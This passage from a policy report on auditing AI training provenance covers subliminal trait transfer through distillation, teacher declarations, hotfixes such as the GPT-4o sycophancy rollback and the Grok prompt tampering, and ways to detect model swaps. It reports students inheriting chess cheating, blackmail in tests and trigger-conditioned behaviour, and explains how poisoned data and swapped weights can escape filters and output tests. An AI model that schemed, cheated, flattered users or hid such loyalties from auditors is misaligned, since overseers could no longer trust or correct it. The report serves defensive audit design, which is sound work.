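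Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) try to explain that in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and they found that training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. They also added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to a model. For four animals, this never produced the preference, and those four preferences didn't transfer through numbers either.

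This account fits simple preferences well. It also explains why different models rarely pass them on to each other, since each model represents "cat" by a different direction. But it seems incomplete for more complicated traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best single shift found reached only 48.8%.

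### How far the effect reaches

*Beyond Owls* is relevant to secret loyalties because it tested behaviour that would worry a company. In each case in the table, the student started from the same base model as its teacher and trained on unrelated material.

| Behaviour | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% when the name is male |
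| Trying to cheat at computer chess | Every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French result shows that a student can inherit both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it from training data containing only numbers. Dubiński and colleagues mention secret loyalties as a reason for the research but didn't test one. Their students fell well short of their teachers, and the amount of transfer varied a lot with the set-up. A loyalty that requires judgement about when to act may be harder to pass on than a rule about names.

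Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile but also describe it as a possible route for data poisoning. In one experiment, a student model answered "wolves" about 50% of the time with its usual system prompt, but only 13% without it. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and concluded that the effect was an artefact of training with small adapters.

Their conclusion about adapters hasn't held up. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-tuned training settings and much more data in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while one with a very small adapter named them 87% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Companies distil on large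 datasets, so they can't count on full fine-tuning to protect them. The same data can also be nearly harmless in one run but not in another, so an auditor needs to know how the developer used it.

The requirement for a shared base has also weakened, though less clearly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes transfer as most consistent when both models derive from the same base, and Dubiński and colleagues saw no letter-counting ability pass from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between small research models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, although the effect was usually slight when the student learned from written numbers. Among students that beat every control, the typical gain was 35 percentage points with a shared model and less than one point when the starting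 weights and the order of the data both differed.

With on-policy distillation, by contrast, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the teacher from a different base had more effect than a teacher made from the student's own base. Some of this transfer was easier to explain than in the number experiments. The teachers gave words for the animal a higher probability, and transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Inspecting the training text would not have revealed any of this, however, because they had already screened it for references to the animal.

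### Traits in ordinary answers

Most distillation uses ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which can pass on a trait in more ways. To test this, Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 10,000 questions from Olmo 3's training data, then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the answers. The student picked up two of the habits they were studying: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both habits largely disappeared when the answers to the same questions came from other companies' models.

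The researchers found small groups of questions, between 5% and 10% of the total, that seemed to be responsible for the habits. Questions that mentioned dates seemed to cause the first habit, and questions that involved role-play the second. Filtering out these questions had almost no effect, but keeping them and using another model's answers removed the habits. The teacher's other answers were apparently enough to pass on the habits when nothing contradicted them.

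In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found much the same with open models, including in a case that looks more like a loyalty. Qwen3.5-9B often repeats the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. Conmy trained a small Llama model on its answers to about 20,000 general questions, after removing the only four items that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. The Llama model then denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on those subjects, up from about 1%. Adding 660 questions about China, answered by a more honest model, reduced this to about 5%.

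These probably aren't cases of subliminal learning in the strict sense. Google DeepMind notes that its teacher and student started from different weights, and Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible. Feng and colleagues describe a similar dispute over "phantom transfer", where a preference survives heavy filtering of ordinary answers and passes to unrelated models. People and AI judges who read the filtered data closely could often find faint traces of the preference.

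For a declaration, the practical result matters more than the mechanism. In both studies, the student's behaviour depended on which model had written the answers, even after filtering meant to remove the trait from the data.

### What to declare about a teacher

The least demanding option is to leave teacher models out of the declared process. The European Commission leaves them out when it counts compute, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models, though neither was trying to detect hidden goals. Auditors would then have to rely on the training data and on tests of the student. A developer could argue that these are enough, but the experiments above make that hard to accept for the data, and testing the student is difficult too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up a trait related to the teacher's, either alongside the same trait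 or instead of it, so an auditor who tests for one named trait may miss a related one.

Better tools may narrow the gap. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify inherited traits from the change in the student's weights, and cites other research that recovered a teacher's trait from the data the teacher generated. The weight method looks for directions that correspond to particular words. It should therefore work better for a favourite animal than for a loyalty that appears only under some condition, so it isn't yet a reason to leave the teacher out of the declared process.

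A middle option is for the developer to name the teacher. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. For model-written data, this would mean recording which model produced each sample. A 32-byte fingerprint for each of ten million samples takes up only 320 megabytes, and one entry per job takes up far less. If somebody later finds a fault in a teacher, the developer can use these records to list every student trained on its output. Auditors could also ask for an experiment like Google DeepMind's, in which another model answers the same questions and the developer retrains a small student to see what changes.

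But a teacher's name can be misleading. The teacher in the owl experiment was ordinary GPT-4.1 with an extra instruction, so a fingerprint of its weights would have matched the clean model. An entry for a teacher, even one that auditors have already attested, therefore has to include the instructions it ran under and anything else that altered its behaviour at the time.

The most demanding option is to declare the teacher in full, with its own runs and data, and let auditors test it. Testing the teacher can be much more productive than testing the student, because the trait is often stronger in the teacher. In the French example, if one test question in a hundred contains a female name, an auditor who asks 200 questions would have about an 85% chance of seeing at least one French answer from the teacher, but only about 38% from the student. The trait isn't always stronger in the teacher,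 though, since Google DeepMind's students resorted to blackmail more often than their teachers did.

Testing a teacher model also can't replace a record of how it was trained. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts of the preference, depending on how their own training documents had expressed it. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires looking at its training data as well as its behaviour.

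A compromise that required the full declaration only when teacher and student share a base model would exempt the teachers that matter most. A large model can't share its starting weights with a smaller one, so the rule wouldn't have covered Behemoth, and it wouldn't cover any very large internal model that a company distils into a cheaper product. It would also fail to account for Google DeepMind's result and most of the on-policy transfer between different models. It would still cover the cases where transfer through unrelated data is strongest, and it would add little work because the shared pretraining is already on the list.

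The better rule is to declare every teacher that the developer made itself, whatever its base model. Knowing which teachers share a base with the student still helps auditors decide where to look hardest for traits that leave no trace in the text.

### Secrecy and recursion

Companies will object that this exposes models they have good reason to keep secret. The existence of a stronger internal model, its size and its training data would interest competitors, and every additional person who knows about it could leak the information or become a target for spies. This is a serious risk, and a promise of confidentiality doesn't remove it.

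Disclosure about an internal teacher can be fairly limited. The public needs to know only that the teacher exists and how thoroughly somebody has checked it. The student's auditors may not need to know how the company built it, but they would need the instructions it ran under and the data it produced. A separate team could examine the teacher on the company's premises and issue an attestation tied to its fingerprint, and the student's auditors could confirm that the fingerprint matches the one in the training records. If the company refuses to let any outsider examine the teacher, the company should state this in the declaration, and the auditors can limit their attestation accordingly.

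The other objection is that a full declaration of one model must also cover the model that taught it, that model's teacher, and so on. Tracing can stop at a teacher that auditors have already attested, as it does for other ancestors. The list also grows more slowly than one might expect, because companies tend to reuse their strongest models as teachers. If five internal models wrote the training data for twenty products, the company has to document only five teachers.

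A rule that covers only a developer's own teacher models creates an incentive to use someone else's. A company could avoid declaring an internal model by buying outputs from a competitor's model, whose weights and history it can't document. The developer should therefore declare any outside teacher without an attestation as unexamined, and state how much of the student's training data that teacher generated or scored.

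## Continued pretraining and hotfixes

Developers keep changing their models after release, but an auditor attests to one set of weights running under one set of instructions. If the developer changes either, the attestation may no longer describe what customers are using, and somebody has to decide whether the change needs a new declaration.

### How a released model changes

The largest changes come from continued pretraining, in which the developer trains an existing checkpoint on a large amount of new data, perhaps to update its knowledge or improve it in a particular language. Engineers usually mix in some of the old data so that the model doesn't forget what it learnt. Context extension is a shorter form of continued pretraining that uses very long documents to increase the model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once. A developer can also resume reinforcement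 learning with new tasks or new reward signals.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its May 2024 launch, each with new post-training. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. OpenAI post-trains from a pretrained base model, so a new version may descend from the base rather than from the version it replaces. Several products can also share a base, so a chat assistant and a coding assistant might have the same pretraining but completely different reinforcement learning.

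Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates, particularly at OpenAI, make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. The European Commission avoids this problem by treating all of a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle. That works for a continuing legal duty, but an auditor can't vouch for weights that don't exist yet, so a declared process has to end each time the developer fixes a set of weights for release. Further training then begins a new process, which can build on the old one.

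### Three tests for a new declaration

The strictest test requires a new declaration whenever any weight changes. Comparing fingerprints is enough to apply it. Developers can also predict the result, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that companies need to anticipate which modifications will trigger new obligations.

This test also produces some false alarms. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists alterations that can't substantially change behaviour, such as storing the weights in a different file format. The new file would have a new fingerprint even though every weight was the same. The paper lists quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, with fine-tuning and pruning as alterations that can change behaviour.

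A second possibility is to compare the compute used for the change with the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission does this when a company modifies someone else's model. As a rough guide, if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, the company becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's legal duties. The Commission expects a modification of that size to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

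The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this limit. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the limit would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could continue pretraining on almost five trillion more tokens without reaching it. The fine-tune on 10,000 conversations from the earlier compute example would use 1/500,000 of the limit.

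Suppose those conversations teach the model to recommend one supplier whenever a government department asks for advice on buying software. Customers would want to know about this change, but the ratio test would miss it. Lamerton and Roger planted narrow loyalties with small fine-tuning jobs, which suggests that this scenario is realistic.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring behaviour directly, in either of two ways. One compares capability profiles. Auditors score the old and new versions on four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

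d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C₁ to C₄ are the original model's scores, and the primed letters are the modified model's scores. The other way compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions, using a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is how often the two versions agree, and E is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

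The model that favours one supplier would probably pass both tests. Its capabilities haven't changed, so d is close to zero. For CAPA, suppose the questions have four options and both versions answer 80% correctly. E is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If the versions differ on one question in a thousand, CAPA is about 0.997. The model would pass any threshold that allowed for ordinary randomness in its answers.

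Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. They recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work. They also don't set a threshold, because they regard choosing one as a policy decision.

| Change | Do any weights change? | Is it over the one-third ratio? | Would behaviour tests notice? |
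|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights in a new file format | No, but the fingerprint does | No | No |
| Quantisation | Yes | No | If performance drops enough |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations | Yes | No | Probably not, if the new conduct is rare |
| Continued pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | Yes | No | Probably |
| New system prompt | No | No | Only if the tests include the prompt |

The best trigger for a new declaration is therefore any change to the weights or to the instructions and filters around them. A change of file format needs only a one-line entry, because auditors can repeat the conversion. A large change in compute or measured behaviour is a good reason to examine an update more closely, but a small one shouldn't excuse the developer from declaring the update.

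### Declaring only what changed

This strict trigger would be unworkable if every update needed a full declaration and audit. A moderate audit takes months, and a company that releases five updates a year might replace each version before its auditors finish.

Since tracing can stop at an attested ancestor, a developer can declare only the changes made after it. Similarly, according to the European Commission, an outside company that becomes a provider under the AI Act by modifying a model has to document only its modification, including any new sources of training data. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a technical counterpart, recursive attestation, which cryptographically ties each derived model to the verified state of the model before it.

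A declaration of changes would begin with the fingerprint of the attested version. It would then list the runs since that version, with their data, graders and teachers, and anything the developer removed from the recipe. It would end with the new weights' fingerprint and the current instructions and filters. Suppose a laboratory declares a model with nine runs in its ancestry and then releases two updates, each adding two runs. Full declarations for all three releases would list 9, 11 and 13 runs, 33 entries in all. If the laboratory declared only the changes for each update, the total would be 13.

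If each update restarts from the pretrained base, the most recently released version isn't an ancestor of the new one. The attestation should therefore record the base's fingerprint separately, so that later declarations can start from that base.

Auditors still have to test the whole model. OpenAI found that several changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial individually but may have combined to make it behave badly. An auditor who examined each change separately could have approved all of them.

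Small changes can also add up over several updates. Suppose auditors look more closely whenever d exceeds 0.5, and each of ten updates moves one score by 0.1 in the same direction. No single update reaches the limit, but the tenth version is 1.0 away from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour simply adding the differences, partly because this tracks such sequences. Auditors should therefore compare each version with the last one they examined in full.

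An attestation also needs rules for when it lapses. The European Commission allows providers to argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. An attestation could lapse on the same grounds, as well as on a fixed date. If a base model's attestation lapses because its declaration left something out, every attestation that relies on that base model should lapse too.

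### What counts as a hotfix

Some changes can't wait even for a short declaration. A hotfix is an urgent change to a deployed model or its instructions, made outside the normal release process. It may change the weights, through a short fine-tuning run or a return to an earlier version. It may also change the system prompt, which is text that the company puts before every conversation and that users usually don't see, or a filter, which is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers.

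Changes to prompts and filters can take effect within minutes and leave the model's fingerprint the same, so an auditor who checked only the weights would miss them.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

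This change was authorised and had gone through the company's normal review. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The results of automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

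By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The April update was routine, but the prompt change and the rollback were hotfixes.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little information about the changes. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

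A declaration of changes would have given auditors the missing detail about the new reward signal, though they might still have failed to predict its effect, as OpenAI's own staff did. The signal also deserves an entry because, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, outsiders could deliberately use such ratings to shift a model's behaviour over time without breaking into the company.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

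Employees at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation at least twice in 2025. In February, an employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

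Users found the instruction by reading the prompt, which xAI let them see, and the company removed the instruction as soon as they pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working, but that is only partly convincing, because the change had already reached the public and xAI was relying on users to find it.

After the next change, made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday in May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that xAI's code review had been "circumvented". Users noticed the posts the same day, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* says xAI fixed the problem after a few hours. The company took nearly two days to explain the incident publicly,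 and it didn't say how the employee had obtained the access needed to make the change.

xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review. It also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The May change was conspicuous partly because it was badly written. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the answer about South African politics after posting a photograph from a dog show. She suspected that a mistake in the instruction triggered it far more often than its writer intended. A more careful instruction that applied only to questions about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

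A third incident shows the limits of publishing prompts. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a code update brought old instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Staff had to test the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible. xAI described the incident as an error, and nobody appears to have planned it.

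One of those lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history, and recommended that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when deploying it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still regularly publishing its prompts that November, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. xAI was more open than some competitors, but a published prompt helps an auditor only if the model actually receives it.

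### An emergency procedure

These cases suggest a procedure for urgent changes that specifies which changes count as emergencies, who must approve them, how soon the developer must declare them, and how long they can stay in place without review. The time limits in the table are judgements, and a developer and its auditors could agree on others.

| Permitted change | Approval | Declare within | Review within |
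|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to an attested version | Two people | 24 hours | No extra review |
| Blocking more with a filter, or switching off a feature | Two people | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Changing the system prompt | Two people, one from another team | 24 hours, with the full text | 14 days |
| Fine-tuning briefly to correct a fault | Two people, one from another team, after standard tests | 24 hours, with the data and new fingerprint | 14 days |

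Any other change, including loosening a filter or giving the model access to new tools, would go through the normal process. Returning to an attested version is the safest option because auditors have already examined it. The developer would also have to restore the instructions and filters that the auditors saw, since new instructions could make the old weights behave differently.

OpenAI's response in April 2025 would have fitted this procedure easily. The second approval might have taken a few minutes, compared with a day for restoring the old version. At xAI, a second approver might well have stopped the change in February. In May the employee bypassed an existing review, so the approval can't just be a company policy, and the serving software should reject any prompt or set of weights that lacks two valid digital signatures.

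When the review period ends, the attestation should lapse but the fix can stay. Removing the fix automatically could be dangerous, for example if it had corrected how a model responds to people who are considering suicide. Losing the attestation would give the developer a reason to complete the review without putting users at risk. After the review, the developer either includes the change in its next declaration or deletes it. Deletion should cover the underlying code, because xAI's July incident came from old instructions that had been left in place and were reactivated.

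An attacker could call a harmful change an emergency. Even a stricter filter can serve someone's interests, for instance by blocking criticism of a politician. The procedure limits this risk because at least two people must take part and auditors see the change within a day, but a loyalty could do damage before then. Auditors should also check how often a company uses the procedure, since a company that declares an emergency every week is probably avoiding ordinary review.

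Developers could also save time by having some fixes attested in advance, such as a stricter filter kept in reserve. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the original assessment. Advance attestation is less promising for fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

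### Matching the served model to the attested one

All of this assumes that the company is serving the model it declared. Davidson's Forethought note warns that an attacker may find it easier to swap a deployed model than to poison its training. The attacker can't be sure what a model will learn from poisoned data, but can fine-tune or prompt a copy of the model to be disloyal and keep testing it until it works before swapping it in.

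Davidson concludes that machine-learning techniques can't help with swapping and that it is purely a security problem. He is right that no audit of the honest copy will reveal a swap, though some of the methods below compare the served model's computations with those of the attested one. Unlike poisoning, swapping makes the weights in use differ from the attested weights, so anyone able to compare the two can detect it. Banerjee and Aarne share the concern and recommend signing checkpoints and checking fingerprints at each stage of development.

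The company can take those fingerprints itself, but outsiders have to trust its report. Trusted hardware reduces this problem because its chips can use a built-in key to sign a statement about what they are running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that takes the weights' fingerprint once at start-up and then certifies that this model produced a given output under a given system prompt. One signed statement can cover a whole batch, which reduces the overhead. *KNOX* (2026) similarly ties each answer to the weights and the input, including the prompt. Covering the prompt is essential because a check on the weights alone would have missed the changes to Grok's instructions.

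Auditors can also replay some of the computation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the model's internal values at several points while it answers. A customer can then choose one block of the model, recompute it on trusted hardware, and check whether the values match. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a guarantee that requires less computation. It detects a provider that commits to one model and runs another, but it doesn't cover every way of cheating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that matching internal values show only that a text is consistent with the model, which may not have generated it.

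Full cryptographic proofs require less trust but are still slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes one method, zkLLM, that handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. Frontier models answer far too many questions to prove every answer this way.

All these methods need the provider's cooperation. The same survey found only one defence against substitution that customers can use alone, which is to compare the service's answers statistically with answers from the reference weights. With about ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected a distorted model 77% of the time. Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can only check whether the service has changed since they last sampled it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that output-only checks are often not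 very robust against realistic substitutions.

Tests that compare models' answers are especially weak against a secret loyalty, because the disloyal copy can behave like the original almost all the time. If it behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of hitting one. Checking fingerprints or internal values can detect different weights even when the answers are the same.

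Spot checks can still miss a swap that affects only one customer. Suppose auditors replay one in 1,000 answers, chosen at random. If the substitute model gives 5,000 answers, the auditors have a 99% chance of checking at least one of them, but if it gives 500, the chance falls to 39%. Trusted hardware that certifies every answer is therefore the better main defence, with random replays as a backup in case the hardware has a flaw.

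In practice, a company serves more than one set of weights. It may use compressed versions in some data centres, and it may try unreleased versions on a few users, as OpenAI did before its April update. If 1% of 500 million weekly users were in such a trial, 5 million people would be using a model that no auditor had attested. The company should therefore keep a list of approved fingerprints, each marked as attested, temporary or on trial, and the hardware should load only weights that match one. A customer who needs an attested model, such as a government department, could then opt out of trials.

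Control of that list becomes a target. Requiring two signatures for each addition would stop an employee from acting alone, but a chief executive might be able to order two people to sign. Giving the auditors one of the two signing keys would prevent this, but the company might then be unable to fix a dangerous fault at night, when no auditor is available. Automatically notifying the auditors of every addition is a better compromise. It wouldn't stop a bad change, but the executive would know that outsiders could see it.

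## Recording experiments without advance registration

Auditors can trace a model's ancestors only if someone recorded the runs that produced them, often before anyone knew which runs would matter. In the worked example, A17 was an ordinary ablation until the laboratory used the classifier from that run to filter the pretraining data. The most direct way to guarantee a record is to require developers to register every experiment with an outside body before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

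### Registering everything in advance

Registration would give auditors a list that the developer fixed before it knew any results. Nobody could later drop a run because it looked bad, or make up a harmless purpose for one that turned out to matter. The outside body would hold its own copy, so auditors could easily tell if an insider deleted the laboratory's records. A regulator could also object to a dangerous run before it happened, which no later record allows.

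The number of runs makes advance registration impractical. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) counted 96,260 jobs in 75 days on one company's machines, or nearly 1,300 a day. If registering a job took five minutes, that company would have needed about 13 people working on registration full time. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports about 100 jobs an hour on a single cluster.

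Most training runs never end up in a product. *Themis* (2019) examined 85 training projects at a large internet company and found that about 90% were searches over different settings, with a median of 75 jobs each. All 85 came from a tool for tuning settings, so searches probably made up a smaller share of the company's projects overall. But developers who try 75 settings usually keep one or two and never use the other weights again.

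Research plans also change daily. A researcher who sees that a learning rate is too high will start another run within the hour, and tuning software often picks each new setting based on the results so far. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a provenance system "cannot demand that a training procedure be fixed up front". In SciCheck, researchers can still commit early to a dataset and to what the finished model must achieve, and the ledger keeps every blueprint they later post, including the rejected ones.

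Developers would object most strongly to the loss of secrecy. A competitor who saw a list of next month's ablations would learn which ideas looked promising before the developer had tried them, and spies could steal several laboratories' plans by breaking into a single registry.

These burdens might be justified if registration caught tampering, but a registered plan shows only what someone said they would run. An insider who wants to plant a loyalty in a model can register a test of a new textbook dataset and then train on a poisoned one. Auditors would need a record of what actually ran to discover this, and once they have that record the plan adds little. Advance notice is useful mainly when a regulator might want to prevent a run, which is a reason to require it for very large runs but not for every ablation.

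### Notice before large runs

Limiting notice to large runs removes nearly all the paperwork. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that only a few jobs in the clusters it studied used thousands of chips.

The EU already has a rule of this kind. Once a provider knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before starting the large pretraining run, because companies allocate computing power before then. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total during training.

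With a two-week deadline, the notice can arrive after training has begun. A provider that finished its estimate the day before the run could notify the regulator as late as 13 days into it.

Erben and colleagues compared six points at which a developer could notify a regulator, from infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, to the end of the run. Earlier notice gives the regulator more time but less reliable information, because the developer may not yet have settled the model's size. Erben and colleagues prefer notice when the developer commits its resources, which their main discussion places a few days to two weeks before training. Their summary instead recommends a first notice three to four weeks before training, so their advice on timing is imprecise. They also recommend that the developer report again after training and when the model is final.

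Continuous training would complicate any such rule because it has no clear starting date. Erben and colleagues suggest that notice could be due when a provider commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

None of these timings would help with a run as small as A17. A regulator notified of pretraining run P would learn that a large model was coming, but not which classifier had filtered its data.

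### Recording runs as they happen

A developer can have its machines record every run automatically and show outsiders the contents only when there is a reason to. The procedure would have six steps:

1. The job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to runs, creates an entry for each run, with the time, the number of chips and the person or AI agent that started it. Nobody fills in a form.
2. Software running alongside the job fingerprints the starting weights, data and code, and later the output files. It signs the result.
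3. The entry joins a sealed log. Every hour the developer sends auditors one fingerprint that covers all the new entries.
4. When a team wants to use a file in a production run, a promotion gate looks for the file's fingerprint in the log. If it isn't there, the file can't enter.
5. Promotion opens the history. Auditors can now read the entry for the run that made the file, and the entries for that run's ancestors.
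6. Auditors also open a random share of the remaining entries.

The hourly fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree. Software pairs up the entries' fingerprints, computes a new fingerprint from each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. Changing any entry would change this final fingerprint, so auditors who hold the 32-byte code can detect later edits without reading any entries. To prove that a particular entry was among 100,000, the developer supplies 17 intermediate fingerprints, about half a kilobyte. Each entry should also contain a random number, because otherwise somebody could guess a short entry's contents and test the guess against its fingerprint.

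*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a working prototype that covers most of the first three steps. The software fingerprints every input and output of a training job, signs the record with a key generated in trusted hardware, and adds it to a log that accepts only new entries. Each record includes the fingerprints of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can follow the chain backwards. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a search-ranking model, both far from what a frontier laboratory trains.

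Tan and colleagues proposed a gate that would allow, quarantine or block each file. A file with missing records would stay in quarantine until somebody supplied them. The gate has to check the file as well as its records. Nguyen and colleagues found that a researcher using SciCheck could log one run honestly and then submit the weights from another. The gate can detect such a swap by comparing the submitted file's fingerprint with the output fingerprint in the log.

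In the worked example, the gate would find the classifier's fingerprint in the entry the scheduler made when ablation A17 ran. Auditors could then see what the classifier was trained on, while the other 199 ablations stayed sealed unless the random draw picked them. If someone had re-saved the classifier in another format to hide its origin, the new fingerprint would not be in the log, and the gate would hold the classifier back. Release should also count as a promotion, so that nobody can label a run an experiment and then sell the result.

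No laboratory appears to have put all six steps together, though some of the parts are ordinary tools.

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scheduler records of time, chips and outcome | In routine use |
| Signed fingerprints of inputs and outputs | Prototype by Spoczynski and colleagues, on small models |
| Log that reveals any later edit | In use for software; the same prototype adapts one to training |
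| Promotion gate | Proposal by Tan and colleagues, with no results yet |
| Opening the history on promotion | Proposal |
| Random opening of other runs | Proposal; Nguyen and colleagues tested random checks within single runs |

Many researchers also use experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, which record settings and results in detail. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these tools typically don't authenticate what they store, so an auditor can't rely on it. They also warn that traditional job schedulers often lack the monitoring needed to produce reliable records. The central records Anthropic plans to introduce in January 2027 might supply some of what these tools lack.

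### What random openings can catch

When a model is promoted, every run that the gate connects to it is opened. Auditors open other runs at random to find tampering that reached the model by a route the gate missed, and to deter false log entries.

Suppose auditors open each sealed entry with probability p, and somebody has tampered with k runs. Each tampered run stays closed with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay closed with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of opening at least one is therefore

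1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to a laboratory with 100,000 sealed runs. In the last column, auditors recognise tampering in only half of the tampered records they open, which has the same effect as halving p.

| Share opened | Runs to examine | Chance of opening a single tampered run | Chance of opening at least one of ten | Chance of recognising at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
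| 5% | 5,000 | 5% | 40% | 22% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 20% | 89% | 65% |

Recognition should have its own column because, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, poisoned data can fool even a careful reader. The figure of one half is only an illustration.

Examining 5,000 runs at two hours each would also take 10,000 hours, more than five people could work in a year. The company in the 2019 count would have produced its next 100,000 runs in about 11 weeks. AI reviewers could do most of the reading, but an insider could test poisoned data against the same reviewers beforehand.

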